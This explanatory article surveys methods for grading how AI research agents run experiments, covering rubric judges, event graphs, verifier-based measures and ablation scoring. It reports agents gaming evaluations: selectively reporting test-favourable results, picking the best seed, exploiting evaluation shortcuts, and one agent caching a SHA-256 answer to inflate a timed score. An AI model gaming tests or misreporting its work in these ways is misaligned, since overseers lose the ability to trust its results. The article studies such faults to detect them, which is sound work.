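# Grading how AI agents conduct experiments rather than what they find

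## What it means to grade conduct instead of findings

An AI research agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. It writes code, launches experiments, reads the results, decides what to try next and usually ends with a report. Most benchmarks for such agents score only the end product, such as the accuracy of a model the agent trained. Newer work scores how the agent conducted its experiments: whether it made a proper comparison and repeated it, and what it did when a result went against it. Most of this work dates from late 2025 and 2026, and much of it exists only as preprints.

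### The basic terms

A *trajectory* is the full record of one agent run: its messages, its commands, its changes to the code and the results it read back. Researchers also call it a log, trace or execution record. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a method for scoring agent logs without an answer key, represents the record as a sequence $(s_1, \ldots, s_T)$. Each step $s_t = (a_t, o_t, m_t)$ holds an action, the observation that came back, and the agent's own notes. It is useful to keep the notes separate from the observations because a note that a result "holds across seeds" is a claim, and any evidence for it is in the observations.

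The *finding* is the conclusion the agent reports at the end of a run. *Conduct* is what the agent did to reach it: which experiments it ran, compared, repeated, discarded and acted on. An *outcome score* is a number for the final result, such as accuracy on a hidden test set. A *process score* is a number or grade for the conduct.

In practice, some process scores depend heavily on outcomes. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, ran seven models on 36 long research and engineering tasks and computed three process measures for each run from the log and the task's verifier, the program that scores each version of the agent's work. GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro had similar final scores (0.663 and 0.652), but the process measures showed that GPT-5.5 was better at turning ideas into working code (0.958 against 0.889) and worse at holding on to gains and recovering from setbacks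 (0.858 against 0.920). Still, two of the three measures rise with the verifier's scores whether or not those scores came from a sound experiment, so they describe how an agent reached a high score rather than how good its evidence is.

### Five practices that graders look for

A *control* is a comparison run that differs from the main run only in the factor under test. *More* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents to reason, includes controls that change only the maximum response length. The starting model, task schedule, number of updates and decoding settings stay the same, so the length limit is the only candidate cause of a difference in the result.

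An *ablation* is a run without one component of a method, which shows how much that component contributes. *ScientistTwo* (2026) describes an automated research system in which one agent plans ablations and another edits the working code to carry them out. The system also uses the results to revise the method, on the reasoning that removing a redundant or harmful part often improves it.

A *fair baseline* is an existing method that gets the same data, compute and tuning effort as the new one. *Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026) reran a comparison between two ways of applying weight decay, a setting that shrinks a network's weights during training. When both methods used the same setting, the newer one won by 0.035 bits per byte (a measure of prediction error). Tuning both methods cut the gap to 0.0026, so poor tuning of the baseline accounted for about 90% of the advantage. The models were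 very small, and the share of the gain that survived tuning grew with model size, from about 10% to 21%.

A *seed* is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, and repeating a run under several seeds shows how much the result varies by chance. Du (2025), in *When +1% Is Not Enough*, trained an image classifier on images with noisy labels, with and without a small change to the training loss. One pair of runs showed a gain of 1.88 points. Over three seeds, the average gain was 1.02 points, with a 95% interval from −1.26 to 2.25, so it is unclear whether the change helped.

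*Hypothesis revision* means changing or dropping a stated idea because a test contradicted it. It is harder to identify in a log than the other four, since an agent can change course without writing down why. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), an agent that worked from a plan moved from hypotheses to tests to evidence, then to further hypotheses or tests, without stating an updated belief. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues found revision after a refutation in 26% of the traces they annotated, though the models they tested are no longer the strongest.

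### Two runs with the same result

Suppose two agents each test a new training method and report the same finding, that the method raises accuracy from 71.0% to 71.5%. Chance variation between seeds has a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The two agents' logs look like this.

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | One training run at default settings | Tuned as much as the new method, ten seeds |
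| New method | Ten tries | Tuned as much as the baseline, ten seeds |
| Figure in the report | Best of the ten tries | Average over the ten seeds |
| Ablations | None | One for each of the method's two changes |
| Prediction | None | In the log before the first experiment |

An outcome score depends only on the finding. Runs A and B have the same finding, so any scoring formula would give them the same score, and a leaderboard would rank them level. A grader could retrain both methods many times to check whether the half-point gain is real or lucky, but the grader would then be running the experiment that Run A left out.

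The logs differ on every row. Run A has no real control, because its two sides differ in the number of tries as well as in the method. Its half-point gain is also about what chance would produce. If the ten tries differ only by seed, the best will be on average about 0.6 points above their mean, even if the method does nothing. Even if the gain were real, we could not tell from Run A which of the two changes produced it. The agent also didn't write down an expectation that the result could have contradicted.

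Run A's finding may still be true, even if the agent reached it carelessly. Run B's finding could be wrong, for instance if a bug in its code favours the new method under every seed. The logs show how much support each agent has for its claim, and Run A's agent has very little.

Both runs have counterparts in the literature. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) uses the term post-hoc selection bias for selective reporting of positive results, which is Run A's main fault. The paper tested two open-source systems that automate research from idea to paper, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. In both, the component that chose which experiments to report had access to test-set results and favoured experiments that did well on the test set, even when their training or validation results were weak. Shi and colleagues found only a handful of plainer cases,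 in which agents built on GPT models reran one recipe with different seeds and kept the best result.

The nearest counterpart to Run B is Xin, who tuned both methods and retrained them under four paired seeds at the smallest model size. Xin also registered three predictions in advance about how far apart the two methods' best settings would be. Two of the predictions fit the data under one learning-rate schedule, but under another the measured ratio was 0.29, while the lowest prediction was 1. Xin reports the mismatch as an open question. If Xin had made the predictions after seeing the data, readers could not have known that any had failed.

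There is also a real case of an agent scoring well without running the experiment. RE-Bench is a set of machine-learning research tasks from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. One task concerns a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's performance to the compute spent on training it. The agent is supposed to train small models at several compute budgets and use the results to predict performance at a larger budget. According to Shi and colleagues, who cite METR's paper, one agent predicted the scaling law without training models across compute scales. Their one-sentence account does not explain how the agent arrived at its prediction. A language model might well supply a plausible formula from what it has read, and a good guess would earn the same outcome score as a prediction based on measurements. But that score would not show whether the agent could do the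 job for a kind of model nobody has written about.

### Why the question arises for agents

Human researchers can take the same shortcuts, but journals have rarely graded their working habits directly, partly because nobody had the records to do so. Published papers usually leave out the dead ends, and even careful lab notebooks give only some of the reasons for a researcher's choices. When an agent runs the experiments, the software around the model can log everything, including attempts left out of the report. Shi and colleagues argue that peer review and replication developed around researchers who could submit only their results, and that this limit no longer applies.

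Luo and colleagues asked a language model to detect methodological faults in the output of automated research systems. Given only the final paper, it classified 51% of cases correctly, about the same as chance. Given the logs and code as well, it reached 74%. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the kind of fault that a research paper alone cannot reveal, in which an agent reports a result that its own code does not produce or describes a method that its logs show it never ran.

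The other reason is the lack of answer keys. Fei and colleagues built 100 research tasks from published papers in seven scientific fields. Each task describes what was known and what remained puzzling, but withholds the paper's conclusion. Thirty of the tasks have a number to beat. The other 70 have a published human answer, but many methods would be acceptable, and there is no quantity a program could compute to show the agent whether it is getting closer. For those 70, the team chose to judge the rigour and self-consistency of the agent's process instead of its agreement with the published answer. A task based on a question nobody has answered yet would lack even a published answer.

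The case for grading conduct is weaker when a trustworthy answer key exists, since an outcome score usually takes less work to produce and is closer to what people want from the agent. Grading conduct is then mostly useful for diagnosis. *Decision-Centric Research* (2026) points out that a run can fail at different points in a sequence of choices, and the final result does not show which choices were appropriate. Ríos-García and colleagues go further, arguing that if an agent reaches a correct answer while ignoring contrary evidence, the result's reliability on new problems is unknown, so even a perfect answer key would leave something out. That seems right for an agent that will later work unsupervised, but it matters less to someone who needs only the one answer and can check it.

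### Consistency, truth and cost

Whether such grading works depends on three separate questions: whether graders can score conduct consistently, whether a good score predicts a true conclusion, and whether the grading is affordable.

Grading is consistent if Run A's log gets about the same score when a second grader reads it, or when the same grader rereads it a week later. This needs checking because the grader is usually a language model, called a *judge*, whose answers vary from one call to the next. Shi and colleagues had one judge score the same records twice and found a median difference of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Consistency is necessary, but a judge can easily achieve it for bad reasons. For example, a judge that gave every long log 0.8 would be perfectly consistent, but its scores would provide no useful information.

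A process score can be a poor predictor of whether an agent's conclusion is true. In *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave three agents a research question about Formula One results and scored each log against a twelve-item checklist of required steps, such as looking up the race calendar and using a code tool for the final sum. The agent built on GPT-4.1-mini earned the highest score, 97 out of 100, but got the answer wrong. The GPT-4.1 agent did the sum without the tool and scored 84, but its answer was right. A single question proves little, and looking up race results is very different from running experiments, but the example shows that a near-perfect process score does not guarantee a correct answer.

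Some process measures also check only whether an agent's statements are consistent with each other. *SCIRIGOR* (2026), which tested 11 combinations of agent and model on open-ended scientific analysis, found that agents' claims tended to match their own reported results even where those results were wrong. Run A would do well on such a measure because its reported score of 71.5 matches a run in its log.

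Grading conduct can take a lot of compute. The method of Shi and colleagues needed a median of 652 judge calls per run, which they consider suitable for evaluation after the fact but too compute-intensive to use as a reward during training. Rule-based measures like those of Li and colleagues need no judge, but they work only where a verifier scores the intermediate steps. Good conduct also takes more work from the agent. Run B needed at least twenty-two training runs, before any tuning, to arrive at the same half point that Run A reached with eleven.

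## Three ways to turn a log into a score

A log like Run A's can hold hundreds of commands and their output. The published designs for scoring such a log differ mainly in how much of the judging they leave to a language model. One design gives the model the whole log and a rubric. Another has the model answer small factual questions and uses code to do the counting. A third uses no judge and works from test scores already in the log.

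### A judge with a rubric

*FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) describes 56 research tasks that 42 physicists built from their own projects. Most of the tasks involve simulation and data analysis in code, so the same grading procedure would suit a machine-learning experiment.

The agent gets a short brief, like one a supervisor might give at the start of a project, and has to choose its own method. It submits numerical results and a paper. A verifier compares the numbers with reference values that the agent never sees. The log, code, output files and paper then go to a separate environment, where a reviewer agent built on GPT-5.6 Sol marks the work against a rubric. Because the reviewer is an agent, it can open and search the files instead of taking in one long prompt.

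The reviewer needs the log to check some of the criteria, such as whether a reported measurement came from any run. The log can also show conduct that someone who read only the finished paper might never learn of. In a task on quantum cryptography, one agent tried to open papers published after the task's cutoff date. In another, agents took more measurements from a simulated apparatus than would be realistic in a laboratory.

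Each rubric combines general criteria, such as whether the agent invented results or validated them, with criteria that a physicist wrote for that task alone. Some criteria are *blockers*, pass-or-fail requirements without which the work is not scientifically valid. The reviewer marks every other criterion 0 (missing or wrong), 1 (partly met) or 2 (fully met), and the physicist gives each one a weight from 1 to 10. If the numbers pass the verifier and the work passes every blocker, the score is

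$$S = 100 \times \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{2\sum_i w_i}$$

where $s_i$ is the mark on criterion $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. The 2 is the top mark, so full marks throughout give 100. If the verifier or any blocker fails, the score is 0.

One task is to find the critical point of a chain of atoms, where the chain switches from a disordered to an ordered state. Its rubric has blockers on basic physics, and its graded criteria include how well the agent modelled the chain (weight 8), how well it extrapolated from small chains to large ones (8), how it related its work to earlier studies (5) and whether it found the right sources (2). Suppose these four were the only graded criteria and an agent earned 2, 1, 0 and 2 on them. Its score would be (16 + 8 + 0 + 4)/46, or 61 out of 100, but it would be 0 if the agent failed even one blocker.

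Blockers make a large difference to the results. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest of the 22 models, passed the verifier in 45.8% of its attempts but both the verifier and every blocker in only 27.4%. For Gemini 4 Argon, the figures were 31.5% and 8.3%. Not all of these failures were about conduct, since many blockers concern the agent's grasp of the physics or what its paper leaves out. The final score also depends on the outcome, because a wrong number reduces it to zero. On a question with no answer key, a grader would have to drop the verifier and use the rubric alone.

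Much depends on who writes the rubric. The physicists had done the underlying research themselves, and other physicists checked that each rubric contained insight that only someone with that experience would have. This takes a lot of expert time, and the rubrics still miss faults that nobody anticipated, unless a general criterion happens to cover them.

The reviewer agent also misreads things. In a task on aligning a sample, it overlooked scans that the agent being graded had run in two of the three attempts. In a fluid-dynamics task, it took marks off because the agent wrote code before a detailed plan, which the task did not forbid. You and colleagues manually checked all 168 of GPT-6 Astra's attempts and found nine that should have passed, eight of which had failed because of flaws in the task.

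The score also depends on the reviewer. The team had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade a set of attempts that GPT-5.6 Sol had graded. For GPT-6 Astra's work, the two reviewers' grades matched on 48 of the 53 attempts that had passed the verifier. For Opus 5.5's own work, Opus 5.5 passed eight attempts that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed and failed only one that GPT-5.6 Sol had passed.

### Counting over an event graph

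Shi and colleagues convert the log into an *event graph* that links each idea the agent stated to the actions that tested it. They then use code to compute the scores from the graph, instead of asking a judge for a grade.

First, code splits the raw log into steps and labels each one by whether it acts on the system under study, the agent's own files or the final submission. It also produces a "world manifest", a file with the task's rules and any set-up details missing from the log, such as the size of the test set. This conversion is the only part that someone has to redo for each new benchmark.

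Next, the judge reads the log five steps at a time and writes short typed notes, or cards. An act card records what an action was for:

- a *check* tests a stated expectation
- a *probe* gathers evidence before a change
- a *commit* carries out the work
- a *revise* changes earlier work after contrary evidence

A proposition card records something the agent wrote, such as a belief, a conjecture, a prediction or an assumption that it built on without testing. Each card must quote the step it came from. Code searches the step for the exact words and discards the card if they are missing. This stops the judge from inventing an experiment, although the judge can still put a real quotation on the wrong type of card.

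Some questions span several steps, such as whether a particular check tested a particular prediction or whether two statements mean the same thing. The method uses a *jury* for these questions, which means the judge answers one closed question three times independently and the majority answer stands. This reduces the effect of random variation between calls, but it does less to correct a consistent misreading because all three votes come from the same model.

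Finally, code assembles the graph without further calls to the model. Every proposition starts as untested and becomes supported or contradicted as checks return results. A proposition can enter the graph from the agent's prose, but only the result of an executed action can support or contradict it.

Most of the scores then follow one rule:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{opportunities taken}}{\text{opportunities offered}}$$

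An opportunity is a situation in the log that calls for a particular response. The agent takes the opportunity if the log shows that response. The opportunities fall under three axes.

| Axis | Opportunity | The agent takes it if |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | A stated belief or conjecture | A result already in the log settles it |
| Evidence | A research belief that rests on such a result | It claims no more than the results showed |
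| Evidence | An assumption the agent builds on | A later check tests it |
| Evidence | A belief stated before any result bore on it | Its first test confirms it |
| Experiment | A check | Its result changes the standing of something the agent wrote |
| Experiment | A launched experiment | The agent reads and judges the result, and does not later withdraw it as a bug, a confound or a misreading |
| Revision | A research idea that evidence contradicts | The agent repairs it or states why it failed |

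The score on an axis is the plain average of its measures. A measure with fewer than five opportunities is left out of the average, though its counts are still reported, and an axis with no usable measure gets no score. Shi and colleagues call this abstention. It keeps an agent that never encountered evidence against its ideas from getting a zero for failing to revise them.

In one of their published runs, 33 of the agent's 59 checks changed the status of something it had written, a rate of 0.56. The agent launched 62 experiments and drew a lasting conclusion from 30 of them, a rate of 0.48. The average of the two rates, 0.52, is the run's score for Experiment. The agent also dealt properly with all three of its contradicted ideas, but the run has no score for Revision because three opportunities are below the floor of five. The floor makes sense here because an agent that revises its ideas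 only half the time would still get three out of three in one run out of eight.

A fourth axis covers reward hacking, which means raising the score by manipulating the evaluation instead of doing the task. The judge checks every commit and revise card for rule-breaking. The rules come from the task description, the manifest and a few standing prohibitions, two of which are training on test items and picking a seed by its score. Several acts that serve one idea count as one instance. With $k$ instances, the score is

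$$\frac{1}{1+k}$$

so a clean run gets 1, one instance brings it down to 0.5 and three bring it to 0.25. The formula ignores the length of the run on purpose. If it divided the instances by the number of acts, one hack would almost disappear in a long log.

This design works badly when an agent's reasoning is missing from the log. On PostTrainBench, where agents train a small language model for a target test, Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.78 for Evidence, the highest of six models. For Experiment it averaged 0.08, against 0.51 for GPT-5.5. Shi and colleagues' explanation is that some models' records omit their reasoning. Every experiment counts as an opportunity, but the agent gets credit only if it writes down what the result meant. A score of 0.08 could therefore come from a careless experimenter or from a careful one whose reasoning wasn't recorded. Pure hyperparameter search causes a similar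 problem, because agents often express their reasoning only through the values they change.

Some definitions are also questionable. A conjecture written before its test lowers the first Evidence measure, because no result in the log settles it yet, even though predicting a result in advance was one of Run B's strengths. The method does record how often an agent states a proposition before testing it, but it treats this as one of six traits of research style, neither good nor bad, and leaves it out of the competence scores.

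### Rules computed from recorded test results

Li and colleagues use three process measures that need no judge. Their 36 tasks cover model development, system optimisation, puzzles and GPU programming. Each task has a correct but deliberately weak starting program, a time limit of 2 to 12 hours and a verifier that scores every version from 0 to 1, on a scale partly set by an expert's solution. Seven models tried each task three times, for a total of 756 runs. The team told the agents to save a version after every iteration, so each run produced a series of scores $x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_T$. The team removed saves that changed only notes or other bookkeeping.

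*Solution Framing* measures how soon the agent reached a good score. It uses the running best, $h_i = \max(h_{i-1}, x_i)$, over the first 20 versions. If the run is shorter, its last running best fills the remaining places. The measure averages the early, middle and late parts of this series with equal weight:

$$C_1 = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} h_i + \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=6}^{10} h_i + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=11}^{20} h_i\right)$$

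*Execution* measures whether the agent's changes worked. Each version after the first gets 0 if it fails to run or gives incorrect results. A working version gets 1, or less if the agent's code failed to build along the way: 0.85 after one failed build, 0.70 after two, 0.60 after three and 0.50 after four or more. $C_2$ is the average of these scores.

*Feedback Control* has two halves. Retention, $A_1$, is the final score divided by the best score in the run, or 1 if the agent lost less than 0.01. Recovery, $A_2$, concerns dips, which are drops of more than 0.01 from one version to the next. For each dip, the agent earns

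$$q = \frac{\rho}{L} \times D$$

where $\rho$ is the share of the lost score that it won back, $L$ is the number of versions this took, and $D$ is a discount between 0.5 and 1 for extra attempts that it tested between saved versions. $A_2$ is the average of $q$ over all dips. $C_3$ is the mean of $A_1$ and $A_2$, or $A_1$ alone if the run had no dips.

Suppose an agent saves five versions that score 0.2, 0.5, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, with one failed build before the third.

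- The running best is 0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and then 0.6 to the end, so Solution Framing is (0.46 + 0.6 + 0.6)/3, or 0.55.
- Execution is the average of 1, 0.85, 1 and 1, or 0.96.
- The agent kept its best score, so retention is 1. It needed two versions to recover fully from its one dip, which earns 0.5. Feedback Control is 0.75.

If the agent had stopped after the second version, its final program would have been worse, at 0.5 instead of 0.6. Solution Framing would have dropped to 0.48, but Execution and Feedback Control would both have been a perfect 1. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a short run can score high on Feedback Control without showing any recovery from setbacks.

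In their comparison of GPT-5.5 with Gemini-3.1-Pro, for example, the two models had similar outcomes and the same Solution Framing score (0.555), but GPT-5.5 scored higher on Execution and Gemini scored higher on Feedback Control. The more detailed figures suggest that GPT-5.5 copes better with setbacks, despite Gemini's higher Feedback Control score.

| Average per run | GPT-5.5 | Gemini-3.1-Pro |
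|---|---|---|
| Versions evaluated | 10.1 | 2.5 |
| Share of its eventual best score in the first version | 45% | 84% |
| Dips per version | 13.4% | 6.9% |
| Retention | 0.959 | 0.988 |
| Recovery after a dip | 0.614 | 0.323 |

Gemini started with a good score and tried few changes. GPT-5.5 started lower and made about four times as many versions. Its score dropped more times, but it recovered better from the drops. Gemini leads on Feedback Control mostly because it kept its best score and had few setbacks to recover from.

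These measures have an advantage over a judge because the same records always give the same score. But the records have to be complete. After removing the bookkeeping saves, the team had to recompute Execution for 139 runs. For 22 of them, replaying the log did not reproduce the stored value, so the team inferred the score from the values the formula could have produced.

The more serious limitation is that the formulas reward quick and steady improvement in the task score, whether or not the agent runs a control, an ablation or a second seed. An agent that changes five things at once and gains 0.1 does as well as one that tests each change separately. Chance can also affect the results, because a drop of more than 0.01 counts as a dip whatever caused it. Model development had the lowest Feedback Control of the four task families (0.743), perhaps partly because training results vary from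 run to run.

Cheating also raises these scores if the verifier misses it. Li and colleagues used a language model to classify the best of three solutions for each pairing of model and task. It labeled 16 of the 252 solutions as shortcuts that exploited the evaluation, and eight of those came from GPT-5.5. In a separate experiment, agents received lessons from an earlier task. One task was to speed up SHA-256, a function that computes a fixed-length fingerprint of a file. Gemini-3.1-Pro stored the answer during the warm-up and returned it during the timed test, for an apparent gain of 0.620. The Solution Framing formula would score a gain like that as an excellent idea.

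### Run A under the three designs

Run A compared one untuned baseline run with the best of ten tries of a new method and reported a half-point gain. Whether a rubric catches this depends on whether its author anticipated unequal tuning. If the rubric has a blocker for it, a reviewer with the log can count one baseline run against ten tries of the new method and fail Run A. A reviewer with only the report would see 71.0 and 71.5 and could not know about the other nine tries. If the author did not think of unequal tuning, the best chance of catching it is a general criterion about whether the evidence supports the claim.

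The event graph shows one of Run A's faults. If the ten tries differ only by seed, reporting the best one breaks the standing rule against picking a seed by its score. This counts as one instance of reward hacking, which gives a score of 0.5. Evidence and Revision would probably get no score, because the agent made only one claim and no result contradicted it.

The Experiment score depends on how the judge labels the ten tries. If the agent noted whether each one beat the baseline, it gets credit for 10 of 11 experiments, or 0.91. It made no prediction, so no try could change the standing of anything it had written. If the judge labels the tries as checks, the share that could do so is 0 out of 10, and the two measures average 0.45. If the judge labels them as probes, there are no checks to count, so the second measure is left out and the Experiment score is 0.91. Neither score reflects the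 untuned baseline or the missing ablations.

Run B, which tuned both methods and trained each with ten seeds, might not do much better. A check counts only if it is the first to support or contradict a statement, or if it reverses an earlier result. If Run B's agent launched its seeds one at a time and they all favoured the same method, only the first comparison would count, and the repetitions that make the finding believable would lower the score. If the agent launched them all from one script, the log might show a single check, and the repetitions would no longer lower the score. Agents that run the same experiments could therefore get different scores because they organised their commands differently.

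Nothing in Run A counts as a fault under the rules of Li and colleagues. If the verifier's score is the accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, every try runs without a failed build, and no try falls more than a full point below the one before it, then Solution Framing is about 0.71, and Execution and Feedback Control are both 1. The running best never goes down, so one lucky seed raises Solution Framing for the rest of the run. Run B could easily get the same three scores.

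### Weighted sums, blockers and separate axes

Even when graders agree on every criterion, the score depends on how they combine the marks. Suppose a rubric for Run A has these five criteria, each marked from 0 to 2.

| Criterion | Weight | Run A's mark |
|---|---|---|
| Every figure in the report matches the log | 5 | 2 |
| The write-up is clear | 3 | 2 |
| The report discusses earlier work | 2 | 2 |
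| Both methods get the same tuning and number of runs | 5 | 0 |
| The gain exceeds chance variation between seeds | 5 | 0 |

A weighted sum gives Run A 20 points out of 40, or 50%. Cutting the last two weights from 5 to 2 raises its score to 71%. If the last two criteria are blockers, it gets zero. Two separate axes give it 100% for reporting and 0% for the comparison.

The gap can be just as wide in real data. In the first round of grading by You and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra's 168 attempts averaged 83% on the graded criteria, but only 25 of them passed the verifier and every blocker. Anyone who saw only the average would think the agent usually came close to publishable work.

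Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ClawTrack*, combine several of these methods. They tested agents on 320 everyday tasks in areas such as finance, travel and office work. A judge marks each turn, meaning one round of thought, action and observation, on five-level scales for goal alignment ($g$), efficiency ($e$), use of information ($i$) and checking of results ($v$). The score for the turn is

$$g \times (0.4e + 0.4i + 0.2v)$$

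The rest of a turn's score is multiplied by its goal alignment, so a turn spent on an irrelevant goal scores zero however efficient it was. The run's process score is the average over its turns. To pass, the agent needs a process score of at least 0.60 and a separate score of at least 0.75 for the result. In one run, the agent got a perfect task score but only 0.38 for process, because it spent turns 5 to 12 on irrelevant searches before it came across the answer. That run fails, though it would have passed on its result alone.

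This formula would be too lenient for experiments, though. Wu and colleagues gave checking a low weight because many turns have nothing to check yet, which is reasonable for booking a trip. But an agent with full marks on everything else could skip every check and still score 0.80. Averaging over turns also hides single bad decisions. If Run A took forty turns and scored 0.8 on each, except for a zero on the turn where it chose the luckiest try, its process score would be 0.78, well above the threshold. The $1/(1+k)$ rule of Shi and colleagues handles this better, since one serious breach halves the score however long the run is.

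Blockers deal with single bad decisions too, but they increase the effect of the grader's mistakes. Suppose a reviewer wrongly fails sound work on 5% of blockers, and its errors are independent. With seven blockers, as in at least one of the physics tasks, sound work would have a 30% chance of getting a zero. You et al. also had their reviewer agent grade the physicists' own papers and manuscripts for 33 tasks. These averaged 96.2% on the graded criteria, but in three tasks the physicist's own work failed a blocker, which would have meant a zero under the scoring formula. Either those blockers required more than the original research contained or the reviewer misjudged them.

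Separate axes avoid both problems but give no overall ranking. In Shi and colleagues' PostTrainBench results, GLM-5.2 had the highest average for Revision (0.67), though only half of its twelve runs had enough opportunities for a score, and the lowest average for avoiding reward hacking (0.77). GPT-5.5 was best at avoiding reward hacking (0.96) and in the middle on Revision. Someone choosing between them has to decide which axis matters more. Each axis also still involves some averaging, which is how Run A could get 0.45 for Experiment without testing any predictions.

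Blockers seem the best choice for faults like Run A's, because good writing cannot make up for an unfair comparison. They should probably be few and limited to faults that a reviewer can confirm by counting runs in the log. Graders should also publish which blocker caused a zero, since developers cannot tell from the score alone what their agent did wrong.

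## Scoring controls, ablations and fair baselines

Graders can check Run A's unfair comparison, and many other controls, ablations and baselines, with a simple count or ratio. The three formulas below are illustrations that don't come from any published grader, and each gives the wrong answer in some realistic cases.

### Controls: how many factors differ

To check a control, a grader needs the full settings of both runs, including the code version, the options on the command line, the data, the starting model, the software environment and the training budget. The grader then counts the factors that differ, leaving out the seed. If there are $d$ differences, the score is

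$$\frac{1}{d}$$

A comparison gets 1 if its two sides differ in one way and 0.5 if they differ in two. If nothing differs, the second run is a repeat and isn't scored as a control. Run A gets 0.5 because its sides differ in both the method and the number of tries, while Run B gets 1.

*Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) describes how to test a safeguard meant to stop an agent from taking unauthorised actions. The paper lists ten things to hold fixed while switching the safeguard on and off, including the model, the prompt, the agent's memory, its tools and the events hidden from it. It also warns against treating successive versions of a system as controls for each other. Developers usually change several things between versions, so a log in which version 3 beats version 2 is usually not a controlled comparison.

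Counting the differences between experimental conditions can reveal problems. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (Ellington, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared how well Claude Opus 5 built prediction models when given different amounts of time and numbers of attempts. But some runs used a software environment that hid the best published score from the agent, while others used one that usually showed it. In two of the longest runs, the agent used published scores to estimate how well it was doing. The team acknowledges that the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of compute. A grader who compared the two environments would have seen that the runs differed in more than compute.

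The rule scores Xin's untuned and tuned comparisons of two weight-decay methods in the wrong order. The untuned comparison would get 1 because only the method differed, even though most of the newer method's advantage came from poor tuning, while the tuned comparison would get only 0.5 because each method had its own best setting. A better rule would compare how the agent chose the settings. If both methods had the same number of trials over equally generous ranges, different final settings shouldn't count as a difference.

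The rule also fails if the agent changes a setting but the change has no effect. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes a system in which agents share a record of past experiments. To find out whether the record helps, the team ran the system without it. They removed the record from the agents' prompts and also blocked access to the shared files, where the agents could still have read it. In a normal run, 57.9% of the shell commands that the team could parse went to those files. Even without the block, the settings would have shown a single difference, so a grader also has to search the log for signs that the agents still had the record.

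### Ablations: how many credited parts the agent removed

For an ablation, the grader lists the components that the report credits with the gain and looks for a run without each one. The score is

$$\frac{\text{components removed one at a time}}{\text{components credited in the claim}}$$

If the reports for Runs A and B credit both of the method's changes, Run A gets 0/2 and Run B gets 2/2.

Suppose the two changes are a filter that removes bad training data and a new learning-rate schedule. Run B's agent trains all four combinations and gets these accuracies:

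| | Old schedule | New schedule |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Filter | 71.1 | 71.5 |

Removing the filter from the full method lowers the result by 0.1 points, and removing the new schedule lowers it by 0.4. The two drops add up to the total gain of 0.5, so the schedule accounts for 80% of it. The ratio would still be 2/2 if the report attributed most of the gain to the filter, so the grader also has to check the report's claim against the results.

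In this example, the effects simply add up. If the components interact, removing them one at a time can be misleading:

| | Neither | Filter only | Schedule only | Both | Drop without filter | Drop without schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects add up | 71.0 | 71.1 | 71.4 | 71.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| They work only together | 71.0 | 71.0 | 71.0 | 71.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Either one is enough | 71.0 | 71.5 | 71.5 | 71.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

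In the middle row, each component seems to be responsible for the whole gain. In the bottom row, neither seems to matter, and an agent that dropped both for that reason would lose the half point. The size of the interaction is

$$\text{both} - \text{filter only} - \text{schedule only} + \text{neither}$$

which comes to 0, 0.5 and −0.5 for the three rows.

If a method has two components, the baseline, the full method and the two ablations cover all four combinations. A grader can then detect an interaction by checking whether the drops from the two ablations add up to the full method's gain over the baseline. Three components have eight combinations, and the baseline, the full method and one ablation per component cover only five. If two of the three components can replace each other, removing either one changes nothing, and none of the five runs removes only those two.

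*Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) measures the effects of four components of a coding agent. Testing every combination would take 16 set-ups, but the team tested eight, each with none, two or all four of the components switched on. This design halves the compute and still separates the effect of each component from interactions between pairs. However, it can't distinguish an interaction between two components from an interaction between the other two.

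The ablation ratio would give this design 0/4, because any two of the eight set-ups differ in at least two components. For the same reason, no pair of set-ups could score more than 0.5 as a control. Yet the design can separate a component's own effect from its interaction with another component, which removing the four components one at a time cannot do. A grader should therefore accept any set of runs from which the claimed effect can be calculated.

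### Grading ablation plans against published papers

The ratio takes the agent's list of components as given, so it doesn't show whether the agent chose useful ablations. One way to judge this is to compare the agent's choices with those of human researchers.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM design high-quality experiments?*, built a benchmark called SCOPE from 300 papers at ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR, three leading machine-learning conferences. They chose the papers with the most popular GitHub code from a pool of more than 5,200. The model being tested gets a paper's research problem, related work and method, but not its experiments, which it has to plan itself. GPT-5.2 then compares the plan with the paper's own experiments and scores six parts from 0 to 5: the main experiment, ablations, further analyses, datasets, baselines and metrics.

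The marks for ablations are:

- 0: the plan leaves out the key components or changes several things at once
- 1: several critical ablations are missing
- 2: the plan is clear but less thorough than the paper's, for example about fair comparison
- 3: the plan covers every key component, with small gaps in the detail
- 4: the plan matches the paper's
- 5: the plan is more insightful, rigorous or fair than the paper's

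Liu and colleagues tested seven models, none of which is among the strongest today. Without web search, their average marks were:

| Model | Ablations | Baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 3.99 | 2.27 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.60 | 2.15 |
| Kimi-K2 | 3.32 | 1.89 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.75 | 1.94 |
| Qwen3-Max | 2.61 | 1.75 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.47 | 1.72 |
| Grok-4 | 2.44 | 1.59 |

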